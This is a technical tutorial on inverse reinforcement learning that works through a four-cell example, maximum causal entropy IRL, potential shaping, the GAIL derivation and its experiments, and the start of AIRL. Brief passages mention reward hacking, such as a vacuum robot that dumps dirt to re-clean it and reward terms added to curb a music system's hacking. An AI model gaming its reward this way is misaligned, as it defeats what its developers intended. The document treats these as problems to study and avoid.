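# Inverse reinforcement learning with GAIL and AIRL: recovering a reward function from demonstrations and inspecting it as a heatmap

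## Inferring a reward from behaviour: the problem and its vocabulary

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is pursuing from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores every step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. In IRL, the reward function is unknown, and the observer looks for one that would account for a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. The literature calls the agent behind the demonstrations the expert, though it may be a taxi driver or a program that is only moderately good at its task.

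The obvious alternative to inferring a reward is behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions by fitting a function from states to actions, much as one fits a classifier from photographs to labels. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that cloning doesn't require assuming the expert's actions are optimal for anything. But a clone that makes a small mistake can drift into states the demonstrations never covered, where it has nothing to copy. It also depends on the environment staying the same. If a joystick is rewired so that left means right, the clone keeps pushing it the way the expert did, while a learner that has inferred the expert's goal can plan new actions.

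Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this to the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas argued that people change their decision rules when circumstances change, so a rule fitted to the old circumstances forecasts badly. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's very high tax on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, so past purchases alone could not show how buyers would respond to a cut. Economists instead estimated buyers' preferences under the high tax and used them to calculate what buyers would do at other rates.

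People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what humans intend, first took up IRL as a way to learn human values. Rewards written by hand easily go wrong. In a standard textbook example, a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt gets the most reward by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. In the early to mid 2010s, a rough plan was to infer the reward behind a large database of human behaviour and train an AI to maximise it. Even the plan's supporters thought it naive. By 2022 the field had settled on a cruder method, in which a model learns a reward from people's stated preferences and a neural network is then trained to maximise that reward.

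The other use is auditing. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) proposed IRL for finding the reward that a "natural system" is optimising, and the same inference applies to an artificial one. A developer knows which reward went into training, but not necessarily what the trained system ended up pursuing, and can record the system's behaviour to infer it. Auditing is more demanding than imitation because it requires the reward the system is actually optimising, while imitation can use any reward that leads to the right behaviour.

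### The definitions, on a row of four cells

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the basic version of IRL, the observer knows all of these except r.

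The running example is a row of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from the left. The agent can move left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. The reward is 1 for each step taken in cell 4, whichever way the agent moves, and 0 elsewhere. The discount factor is γ = 0.9.

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected discounted sum of rewards, r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. An agent that starts in cell 1 and always moves right reaches cell 4 after three moves and gets a return of 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + … = 7.29, the highest possible from cell 1.

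Real demonstrators slip, though, and an expert who is optimal in this strict sense never does. One wrong turn in the data would refute every interesting reward. Some assumption about how behaviour relates to reward is unavoidable (any behaviour could come from pursuing one thing well or another thing badly), and the usual one in IRL is that the expert is soft-optimal. A soft-optimal policy maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

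E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + λ H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ], where H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s).

H is the entropy of the action choice. It is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and log 2 ≈ 0.69 when it flips a coin between two. The temperature λ sets how much the bonus counts, and as λ shrinks to zero the strict maximiser comes back. In the example λ = 1. For that temperature, Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives the solution in three lines:

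- Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)
- V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)
- π(a|s) = exp( Q(s,a) − V(s) )

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a now and acting soft-optimally afterwards. V(s) is the soft value of being in state s. In ordinary reinforcement learning, V would be the largest of the Q values. Here the log-sum-exp gives a smoothed maximum, which is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. We can compute V by starting from any guess and applying the first two lines repeatedly. Kang proves that each round multiplies the error by at most γ.

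The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than the state's value. By the third line, it equals log π(a|s) at temperature 1, so an observer who knows the expert's action probabilities also knows the advantages. They are never positive. Even the better action has a Q slightly below V, because V also includes the bonus for giving the other action some probability.

For the four cells the equations give these numbers. The last column is for an expert that starts in cell 1.

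| Cell | Soft value V | Probability of moving right | Discounted share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.23 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 10.87 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 11.84 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 13.01 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

Cell 4 is the most useful cell to check by hand because it has both the reward and a wall. If the expert moves right, it hits the wall and stays in cell 4, so Q(4,right) = 1 + 0.9 × 13.01 = 12.709. Moving left leads to cell 3, so Q(4,left) = 1 + 0.9 × 11.84 = 11.656. The gap is 1.053, which makes the soft value 12.709 + log(1 + e^−1.053) = 12.709 + 0.299 = 13.008, as in the table. The probability of moving right is exp(12.709 − 13.008) = exp(−0.299) ≈ 0.74, so the expert leaves the only rewarding cell about a quarter of the time. It loses little reward by leaving and coming back, and the entropy bonus makes up for part of that loss.

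The last column comes from the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair:

ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies sum to one, and some authors leave it out. Each table entry is the sum over the two actions in that cell. A policy's return is the sum of ρ(s,a) r(s,a), divided by 1 − γ, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every possible reward. Here the return is 0.486 / 0.1 = 4.86. The soft value of cell 1 is 10.23, and the remaining 5.37 is the discounted entropy bonus.

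Economists derived the same equations from different assumptions. In their dynamic discrete choice models, which date back to the 1980s, the agent always chooses the best action, but which action is best depends partly on random private shocks that the observer cannot see. Kang shows that if these shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve) with mean zero and unit scale, the policy is identical to the soft-optimal one, so an observer cannot tell from states and actions alone whether an expert was randomising or responding to something hidden.

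### Why the problem is ill-posed

In 1964, before the problem was called inverse reinforcement learning, the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by watching an optimal controller. Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 1998 and, as Cao and colleagues note, already recognised that it has no unique solution.

If the reward is the same everywhere, whether 0 or 5, every policy collects the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. A constant reward therefore fits any demonstrations. Ruling out constant rewards doesn't help much. If an expert in the four cells always moves right, the reward could be 1 in cell 4, 100 in cell 4, or 1 for moving right in any cell, with no special reward for cell 4.

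Ng and Russell described the full set of rewards that make an observed policy optimal, then chose the one under which that policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. For small problems, a computer can find this reward quickly by linear programming. The heuristic is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen reward is the expert's actual one.

Pieter Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) aims only to match the expert's performance, not to recover the true reward. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation. A learner whose discounted feature totals match the expert's then earns the same return as the expert, whatever the true weights are. The reward remains as ambiguous as before, and the behaviour is now ambiguous too, since many different policies can produce the same feature totals.

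### Maximum causal entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved the ambiguity about behaviour with a principle from statistics. They chose the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that fit the constraints, because this choice adds no assumptions beyond those the data require. When actions have deterministic outcomes, a path's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so paths with equal reward are equally likely and probability falls exponentially as reward decreases.

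They tried this on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles of driving on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. For trips outside the training data, the model was given the start and end, and its most likely route overlapped with the driver's for 79% of the distance. Predicting the fastest route scored 72%, and a margin-based method scored 75%. The gain is modest and concerns only route prediction. Nobody had the drivers' true preferences, so the learned weights could not be checked against them.

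The 2008 method handled chance only by approximation, assuming that randomness in the world has little effect on behaviour. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) removed that assumption in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* by maximising causal entropy, which adds up the uncertainty in each action given only what the agent knows when it acts. The entropy of the whole trajectory also includes the world's randomness. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that maximising it would bias the model towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes merely because those outcomes are unpredictable.

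The optimisation problem is to find the policy with the greatest causal entropy whose expected feature totals equal the expert's. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint, which sets the penalty for violating it. Solving for the policy with the multipliers held fixed gives exactly the soft-optimal equations above, with the weighted sum of features as the reward, so the multipliers are the reward weights. The soft-optimal expert, introduced earlier as an assumption, therefore follows from the entropy principle.

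The algorithm is then a loop:

1. Guess the reward weights.
2. Compute the soft-optimal policy for that reward.
3. Work out the policy's expected feature totals.
4. Raise the weight of each feature that the expert accumulates more of than the policy does, lower the others, and return to step 2.

In the four-cell example, each cell has its own feature, so the weights are one reward per cell, and they start at zero. With zero reward everywhere, the soft-optimal policy chooses between the two actions with equal probability in every cell. Starting from cell 1, its discounted occupancies of the four cells are about 0.40, 0.26, 0.19 and 0.15, compared with 0.18, 0.13, 0.21 and 0.49 for the expert. The first update therefore raises the reward of cell 4 a lot and that of cell 3 slightly, and lowers the other two. The loop stops when the policy's occupancies match the expert's.

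Gleave and Toyer show that the same update also increases the likelihood of the demonstrations, moving toward the reward under which a soft-optimal agent would be most likely to act as the expert did. This interpretation still makes sense when the reward is a neural network instead of a weighted sum, although the entropy argument no longer supports it. Step 2 takes the most computation because it solves a full planning problem on every pass. The adversarial methods GAIL and AIRL avoid this by training a policy alongside the reward.

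Allowing for imperfect experts helped in the 2010 paper's helicopter simulation. Ziebart and colleagues generated five demonstrations of 100 steps each by adding noise to an optimal hovering controller. Maximum margin planning, which looks for a cost function that makes the demonstrations optimal, did badly because no cost function made such noisy flights optimal. The causal entropy model matched the demonstrations' average cost, and a controller that optimised its learned cost did at least as well as the demonstrator. Rawat and Rust describe a later, much larger application of the approach in Google Maps, where a route-preference model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, improved route quality by 16–24%. As of August 2026, they knew of no larger published application of IRL.

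### Potential shaping

Assuming that the expert is soft-optimal rules out a constant reward, under which the expert would choose both actions with equal probability in every cell. This expert moves right from cell 2 with probability 0.81. The assumption also fixes the scale of the reward, since doubling it would make the expert favour the better action more strongly. A large family of other rewards is still consistent with the policy, and a simple count by Cao and colleagues suggests its size. With four states and two actions, the reward has eight numbers and the policy supplies four independent probabilities, so four numbers remain free.

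The best-known members of that family come from potential shaping. Pick any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and add to the reward of each move from s to s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward never changes which policies are optimal. Along any trajectory the discounted added terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. When summed, they all cancel except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts, and no policy controls that. The added terms don't affect the entropy bonus, so soft-optimal policies stay the same too. The paper also proved a converse, that apart from rescaling, any other change to the reward may alter the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends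 the result to the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies.

Ng, Harada and Russell wanted to use shaping to speed up learning by adding helpful intermediate rewards, but it is a nuisance for someone trying to interpret a reward. In the four-cell example, setting Φ to 10 in cell 4 and 0 elsewhere makes the reward for moving from cell 3 into cell 4 equal to 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Staying in cell 4 now has a reward of 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, and leaving it has a reward of 1 − 10 = −9. The soft value of cell 4 drops from 13.01 to 3.01, and the values of the other cells do not change. The expert still moves right with probability 0.64, 0.81, 0.87 and 0.74, so no number of demonstrations from this row of cells can distinguish the original reward for being in cell 4 from a shaped one that rewards entering it, penalises leaving it and gives nothing for staying.

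## Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL): step by step

The maximum causal entropy loop solves a whole planning problem every time it adjusts the reward. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned the need for this computation when the aim is only to act like the expert. Their method, GAIL, trains two neural networks side by side, a policy and a discriminator. The discriminator is a classifier that takes a state-action pair and estimates the probability D that the pair came from the expert and not from the learner. The policy earns more reward when the discriminator rates its behaviour as more expert-like, and the discriminator keeps retraining on the policy's latest behaviour.

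The derivation shows why the discriminator's output is not the expert's reward, even though the policy maximises a reward that came from demonstrations.

### Inverse reinforcement learning as frequency matching

Let J(π,r) be the expected discounted reward of policy π under reward r, and H(π) its expected discounted entropy. Ho and Ermon let the reward take any value at every state-action pair. A function that free can overfit a finite set of demonstrations, so they add a regulariser ψ(r), a convex penalty that is larger for some reward functions than for others. IRL followed by reinforcement learning is then

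- IRL: r̃ = argmax over r of { J(π_E,r) − max over π of [ J(π,r) + H(π) ] − ψ(r) }
- RL: π̃ = argmax over π of { J(π,r̃) + H(π) }

where π_E is the expert's policy. IRL looks for a reward under which the expert does well compared with the best available alternative, and RL then finds the soft-optimal policy for that reward. (Ho and Ermon write everything in costs, which are rewards with the sign flipped.)

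The trick is to work with occupancy measures instead of policies. Each policy has one occupancy measure, and dividing an occupancy measure by its total in each state gives the policy back. In the four-cell row, the expert's frequencies in cell 4 are 0.360 for moving right and 0.126 for moving left, and 0.360 / 0.486 = 0.74, the probability of moving right. If we drop the scale factor 1 − γ, as Ho and Ermon do, J(π,r) is simply the sum of ρ(s,a) r(s,a), which is linear in ρ. The two problems now share a single expression:

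L(ρ,r) = Σ (ρ_E − ρ) r − H(ρ) − ψ(r).

IRL chooses r to maximize L, while the policy chooses ρ to minimize it. L is convex in ρ and concave in r, and the achievable occupancy measures form a convex set, so by a standard minimax theorem, the order of the maximization and minimization doesn't matter. The solution is a saddle point, a pair (ρ,r) where neither side can do better by changing only its own variable. IRL finds r, and running RL on that reward finds ρ.

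Because the order doesn't matter, we can also solve for r on the inside and be left with a problem about the policy only. That is Ho and Ermon's Proposition 3.2:

Running RL on the reward recovered by IRL gives the policy π that minimizes ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) − H(π), where ψ*(x) = max over r of [ Σ x r − ψ(r) ].

The function ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ. Here it is the largest value, over all reward functions, of the expert's lead over the learner in total reward minus the penalty for using that reward function. If the two behave identically, the lead is always zero. So regularised IRL followed by RL amounts to bringing the learner's frequencies close to the expert's while keeping the learner's entropy high, and the choice of ψ determines how closeness is measured.

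### A constant regulariser, and the reward as a price

If ψ is constant, every reward function carries the same penalty. An arbitrarily large reward can then multiply any difference between ρ_E and ρ_π, so ψ* is infinite unless the two are equal. The problem becomes maximising entropy subject to ρ_π(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) for every state-action pair.

As in maximum causal entropy IRL, each constraint has a multiplier, or dual variable, and Ho and Ermon show that the recovered cost function is exactly this set of multipliers. The older IRL algorithms, including the loop for the four cells, are therefore a form of dual ascent. They solve for the policy with the multipliers fixed and then adjust the multipliers.

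In maximum entropy IRL, the entropy term alone would push the learner towards random behaviour, so the reward has to offset it to keep the learner at the expert's behaviour. One reward that does this is log π_E(a|s). Substituting it into the soft-optimal equations gives V = 0 in every state and π_E as the policy. Adding potential shaping gives other such rewards. If the entropy term has weight λ, the reward becomes λ log π_E(a|s), again up to shaping. At λ = 0, nothing pulls the learner away from the expert, so a reward of zero everywhere satisfies the equations. Ho and Ermon set λ = 0 in eight of their nine tasks.

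Exact matching also has practical problems. A few hundred recorded pairs cover almost none of a large environment, so most of the expert's estimated frequencies are zero. To match them exactly, the learner could never visit those pairs, just because the demonstrations didn't include them. Exact matching also requires one constraint for every state-action pair.

Even with unlimited data, a perfect match determines the policy only in states the expert visits. This is harmless for a single agent in an unchanged environment, but it can matter with more than one agent. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) gives a two-player game in which the learned policies match the experts' frequencies exactly and differ from the experts' policies only in a state that neither pair ever reaches. Under the learned policies, one player could gain a great deal by moving the game into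 that state, so these policies are far from an equilibrium, although the experts' policies are an equilibrium.

At the other extreme, ψ can be zero for a small family of rewards and infinite for all others. If the family consists of weighted sums of a few features, the problem in Proposition 3.2 becomes entropy-regularised apprenticeship learning. This method scales to large problems, but if no reward in the family explains the expert's behaviour, the learner can match the expert's feature totals without behaving like the expert.

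### The regulariser that gives a classifier

Ho and Ermon wanted a penalty that allows any reward function, as long as it is positive, and still tolerates imperfect matches. Their choice is

ψ_GA(r) = the expert's average of g(r(s,a)), with g(r) = r − log(1 − e^−r) for r > 0,

and infinity if r is zero or negative anywhere. The penalty explodes as the reward on an expert pair approaches zero and grows roughly in proportion to the reward when the reward is large. It is lowest at r = log 2 ≈ 0.693, a number that comes back later.

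To see where the classifier comes from, write the reward as r = −log(1 − D), with D between 0 and 1. Every positive reward corresponds to exactly one such D. Since e^−r = 1 − D, the penalty is g = −log(1 − D) − log D. Substituting this into the conjugate gives, for each state-action pair,

(ρ_E − ρ_π) r − ρ_E g = −(ρ_E − ρ_π) log(1 − D) + ρ_E log(1 − D) + ρ_E log D = ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D).

Summed over pairs, this is the log-likelihood of a binary classifier that labels expert samples 1 and learner samples 0. So ψ*_GA(ρ_E − ρ_π) is the highest log-likelihood any classifier can reach on this task, and finding the worst-case reward is the same as training an ordinary classifier.

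Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels to those here. Their D is the probability that a pair came from the learner, so their policy minimises the cost log D. Santana (2025) notes in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that most modern implementations, including the widely used *imitation* library, label the expert 1, as here. Mixing up the two conventions trains the policy to avoid behaving like the expert.

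For fixed ρ_E and ρ_π the best classifier has a simple form. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives ρ_E/D = ρ_π/(1 − D), so

D*(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) / ( ρ_E(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a) ).

With frequencies that sum to one, the score of this classifier equals twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between ρ_E and ρ_π, minus log 4. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two, and takes the mean of those two distances. It is zero when they coincide and stays finite even if they don't overlap at all, which is why a learner that misses some of the expert's behaviour isn't infinitely wrong. Ho and Ermon define the divergence as the sum of the two distances, not their mean, so the factor of two disappears. Dropping the constant log 4 leaves GAIL's objective:

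minimise over π: D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λ H(π).

### The algorithm, line by line

Ho and Ermon recognised this objective from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, a 2014 technique in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real photographs. In GAIL the policy's state-action pairs take the place of the produced images and the demonstrations take the place of the photographs. The algorithm starts with random weights in both networks and repeats three steps:

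1. **Sample.** Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs. Ho and Ermon collected 5,000 pairs per round on their small tasks and 50,000 on the larger ones.
2. **Update the discriminator.** Take a gradient step that increases the average of log D over the demonstrations plus the average of log(1 − D) over the new samples.
3. **Update the policy.** Give each sampled pair the reward −log(1 − D), using the discriminator just updated. Add up the discounted rewards that follow each action to estimate its Q value, then make actions with high Q values more likely. If λ is above zero, also push towards higher entropy.

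The third step in the paper uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the action probabilities can move in one update, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new policies. The limit matters because the Q estimates are noisy and the reward is only informative about behaviour close to the learner's current behaviour. Santana takes several passes over the data in step 2 and leaves the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm open, but suggests proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

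GAIL updates the policy only once per round before the reward changes. It also doesn't need the transition probabilities. It only needs to be able to run the policy, though it must run it a great many times.

### From the discriminator to a reward

Suppose a state-action pair has frequency 0.30 under the expert and 0.10 under the learner. The ideal discriminator gives it D = 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Instead of GAIL's reward formula, some methods use log D, and others use the logit, log D − log(1 − D). For an ideal discriminator, the logit equals log(ρ_E/ρ_π), which is log 3 here.

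| Reward formula | Expert visits three times as often (D = 0.75) | Equal (D = 0.5) | Learner visits three times as often (D = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0.288 |
| log D | −0.288 | −0.693 | −1.386 |
| Logit | 1.099 | 0 | −1.099 |

All three rank the pairs in the same order, but they steer a learner differently. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe the logit as even-handed: it pays the learner for visiting pairs it has neglected and charges it equally for pairs it visits too often. GAIL's formula mostly pays for the neglected pairs, and log D mostly charges for the overused ones. (Where an episode can end early, the sign of the reward also gives the learner a reason to prolong it or cut it short, whatever the expert did.)

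GAIL's reward formula has no upper limit either. According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a discriminator that becomes overconfident early in training can rate poor transitions close to 1, which makes the reward spike.

Chirra and colleagues then had a language model propose and recombine reward formulas, keeping those that brought the trained policy closest to the expert. The best of the 200 candidates was an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. It improved on GAIL's normalised return by 12.5% on the game used for the search, and it also had the best average performance on the other games and robot tasks. The curve does not correspond to any valid divergence of the kind GAIL's theory uses. That hardly matters for imitation, but it shows how little the formula has to do with what the expert wants. One can replace the formula with whichever trains best, and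 doing so changes the reward for every state-action pair.

### Why the reward goes flat

If GAIL succeeds completely, the learner's frequencies equal the expert's. Then D = 0.5 at every pair they visit, as Gleave and Toyer also note, and the reward is the same at all of those pairs: 0.693 with GAIL's formula, −0.693 with log D, and 0 with the logit. The regulariser's penalty g is lowest at 0.693, so that is the best reward when the learner and expert no longer differ.

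An ideal, fully converged GAIL discriminator gives a constant reward, which fits every policy equally well and so doesn't show what the expert was pursuing. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) gave this reason in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for calling the discriminator unsuitable as a reward. During training, the learner still stays close to the expert's behavior because, if it drifted away, the discriminator would retrain and reward it for returning. Freezing the discriminator removes this correction.

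At state-action pairs that neither the expert nor the learner visits, the formula for D* is 0/0, so the network's output there depends on how it extrapolates, and a heatmap of the whole state space can show structure that isn't in the data. Also, when λ is above zero, the learner doesn't quite match the expert. The entropy term makes the learner slightly more random, and the discriminator keeps just enough variation in reward to offset this. That variation shrinks along with λ. The smallest positive value Ho and Ermon tried was 0.001, which would leave so little variation that it could easily be lost in a neural network's errors.

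Real runs usually stop before a perfect match, so the saved discriminator's output still varies a lot. That variation reflects how the expert and the learner differed at that moment. The four-cell row shows how misleading this can be. The table gives the frequencies of moving right from each cell and the logit rewards from an ideal discriminator for two learners, one that moves at random and one that always moves right. The true reward is 1 in cell 4 and 0 elsewhere.

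| Move right from | Expert's frequency | Random learner's frequency | Reward against random learner | Always-right learner's frequency | Reward against always-right learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 0.115 | 0.198 | −0.54 | 0.100 | 0.14 |
| Cell 2 | 0.103 | 0.131 | −0.24 | 0.090 | 0.14 |
| Cell 3 | 0.180 | 0.094 | 0.65 | 0.081 | 0.80 |
| Cell 4 | 0.360 | 0.077 | 1.55 | 0.729 | −0.71 |

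Against the random learner, the reward appears to match the expert's goal. It rises from left to right and peaks in cell 4, because a random learner rarely gets there. Against the learner that always moves right, cell 4 has the lowest reward of the four, although it is the only cell the expert is rewarded for. That learner spends 73% of its discounted time there, more than the expert does, so the discriminator's reward pushes it to leave. An ideal discriminator gives an infinite reward to moves to the left, including the move out of cell 4, because this learner never makes them. Both columns are correct as instructions for imitation, but they contradict each other as descriptions of the same expert's goal.

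The same dependence arises when training language models. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, warn that a discriminator fitted only against the initial model can keep rewarding features that no longer separate the current model's answers from the demonstrations. They refit it on recent answers during training, which keeps the training signal useful but leaves no single reward to extract at the end.

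The obstacle is the form of GAIL's discriminator, which adversarial training doesn't require. Chelsea Finn and three co-authors showed in *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) that if the discriminator is given the learner's own probabilities, the optimum of the part still to be learned doesn't depend on the learner. AIRL builds on this change.

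### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Three were small, classic problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot) and driving an underpowered car up a hill. The other six used the physics simulator MuJoCo and ranged from Reacher, a two-jointed arm that has to touch a target, to a humanoid with 376 observed quantities and 17 motor controls. The experts were policies trained with TRPO on each task's true cost function, which GAIL had no access to. The learners trained on 1 to 25 demonstrations, or 80 to 240 for the humanoid, each containing about 50 state-action pairs.

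GAIL was compared with behavioural cloning and two apprenticeship learning methods, feature expectation matching and game-theoretic apprenticeship learning, which restrict the reward to combinations of fixed features. All the methods trained policy networks of the same size, and GAIL and the two apprenticeship methods used the same amount of interaction with the environment.

On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, GAIL almost always reached at least 0.7. With four demonstrations of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, its unscaled score was 4,516, compared with 4,463 for the expert, −494 for cloning, and 734 and 1,008 for the apprenticeship methods. On the humanoid, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size, while cloning stayed below 60% even with 240 demonstrations. On Ant, a four-legged walker, both apprenticeship methods did worse than a random policy. On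 the classic tasks the gaps were much smaller, since the apprenticeship methods came close to the expert and GAIL roughly matched the better of them.

Reacher was the exception. With four demonstrations, the expert scored −4, cloning −11 and GAIL −67, which was worse than a random policy's −43. An entropy weight of 0.001 raised GAIL's score to −32, a statistically significant gain, but GAIL was still well behind cloning. With 11 demonstrations, the two methods were about equal, and with 18, cloning was ahead again.

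GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. On most of the MuJoCo tasks, it trained for 500 iterations of 50,000 state-action pairs each, or 25 million steps. On the humanoid, it trained for 75 million. Ho and Ermon describe this as comparable to the amount TRPO needed to train the experts from the true costs. They suggest starting from a policy trained by behavioral cloning to reduce this interaction.

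These were strong results for 2016. Every score measures how well the learner performs the original task in the original environment. Ho and Ermon had the true cost function but did not compare the discriminator with it, and they did not claim to have recovered it. Fu and colleagues later tried reusing what GAIL had learned in changed environments, and it failed to generalise.

### Where GAIL is used in 2025 and 2026

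The best-known robotics method based on GAIL is the adversarial motion prior (AMP), introduced in 2021. Its discriminator takes pairs of consecutive body states as input instead of state-action pairs, so AMP can learn from human motion capture, where the motor commands are unknown. The discriminator's output becomes a style reward that an engineer adds to a hand-written task reward. *Learning Roller-Skating Motions of Humanoid Robots Based on Adversarial Motion Priors* (Cheng et al., 2026) uses AMP to teach humanoids two human gliding techniques, with task rewards for speed, posture and safe contact.

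The style reward can be a small part of the total. In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), the task gets 90% of the weight and a motion prior learned from 127 clips of people walking gets 10%. The prior rates motions only for general plausibility. In *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026), Mo, Gu and colleagues made the prior depend on the current goal, so that it favours running when the target is distant and walking when it is near. This improved task returns on all five of their simulated tasks.

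Some demonstrated movements may also be impossible for the robot if its body differs from the demonstrator's. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026) tested a state-only version of GAIL on a simulated point that had to reach a goal, using demonstrations that were partly too fast for it to follow. The plain method succeeded in 15% of trials. Giving less weight to demonstrations unlike anything the learner had experienced raised this to 90%. The team also ran the method on a real quadruped.

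*HuMBLE* (2026) trains a humanoid controller directly from reference motions, avoiding adversarial training because it can be sensitive to reward scaling, discriminator design and tuning. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the adversarial reward, in its logit form, but adds target actions for the states the learner visits. The method beats strong baselines on six navigation, manipulation and locomotion benchmarks.

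In language-model training, the demonstrations are good answers and the policy is the model that writes new ones. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues train a second language model as a judge. The judge is given a question and an answer, but not the reasoning, and estimates the probability that the answer came from the reference set. That probability is the policy's only reward. On multiplying four-digit numbers, this worked as well as rewarding correct answers directly, if the judge was capable enough. On a harder task, editing a program so that its arithmetic reaches a target number, training with the largest judge overtook training with direct rewards after 4,000 steps. These results are evidence against the worry that a discriminator learns only to detect length and formatting.

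Wiliński and colleagues restrict their discriminator to eight features of a response, such as helpfulness and length, so that a person can inspect the weights. When they applied their method to a model already fine-tuned on 4,000 demonstrations, it raised that model's win rate against the original model from 79.0% to 85.8%.

Other projects add the discriminator to a different reward to discourage the model from exploiting that reward. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) rewards a language model's answer for resembling human answers only if it passes an automatic correctness check. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) adds GAIL's −log(1 − D) to the task reward of a system that accompanies a musician with chords. This term is smaller for chord sequences that sound unlike real music, even if they score well on the task.

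## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL): step by step

Like GAIL, AIRL trains a policy against a discriminator. In GAIL, the discriminator network outputs the whole comparison between expert and learner, and we can't separate the expert's reward from it afterwards. AIRL computes the learner's side of the comparison with a formula, so the network only has to learn the expert's side.

### A reward inside the discriminator

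The idea comes from *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, where Finn and three co-authors compare whole trajectories. Let p(τ) be the probability that the expert produces trajectory τ, and q(τ) the probability that the learner does. As in GAIL, the ideal discriminator is the expert's share, p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)), and an ordinary network has to learn this entire ratio from examples. But the learner is a computer program, so we can look up how likely it was to take each action. Finn and co-authors put the known q into the formula and left only p to be learned. For p they used the maximum entropy model, with R(τ) as the trajectory's total reward:

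D(τ) = (exp R(τ) / Z) / (exp R(τ) / Z + q(τ)).

Z is the constant that makes the expert's probabilities sum to one. The environment's transition probabilities multiply both terms of the comparison, so they cancel.

This discriminator is optimal when exp R(τ) / Z equals p(τ), whatever q is. Implementing it takes only a small change to the code of a standard classifier, which passes a score through a sigmoid to get a probability. Here the score is R(τ) − log q(τ), with −log Z as a trainable offset.

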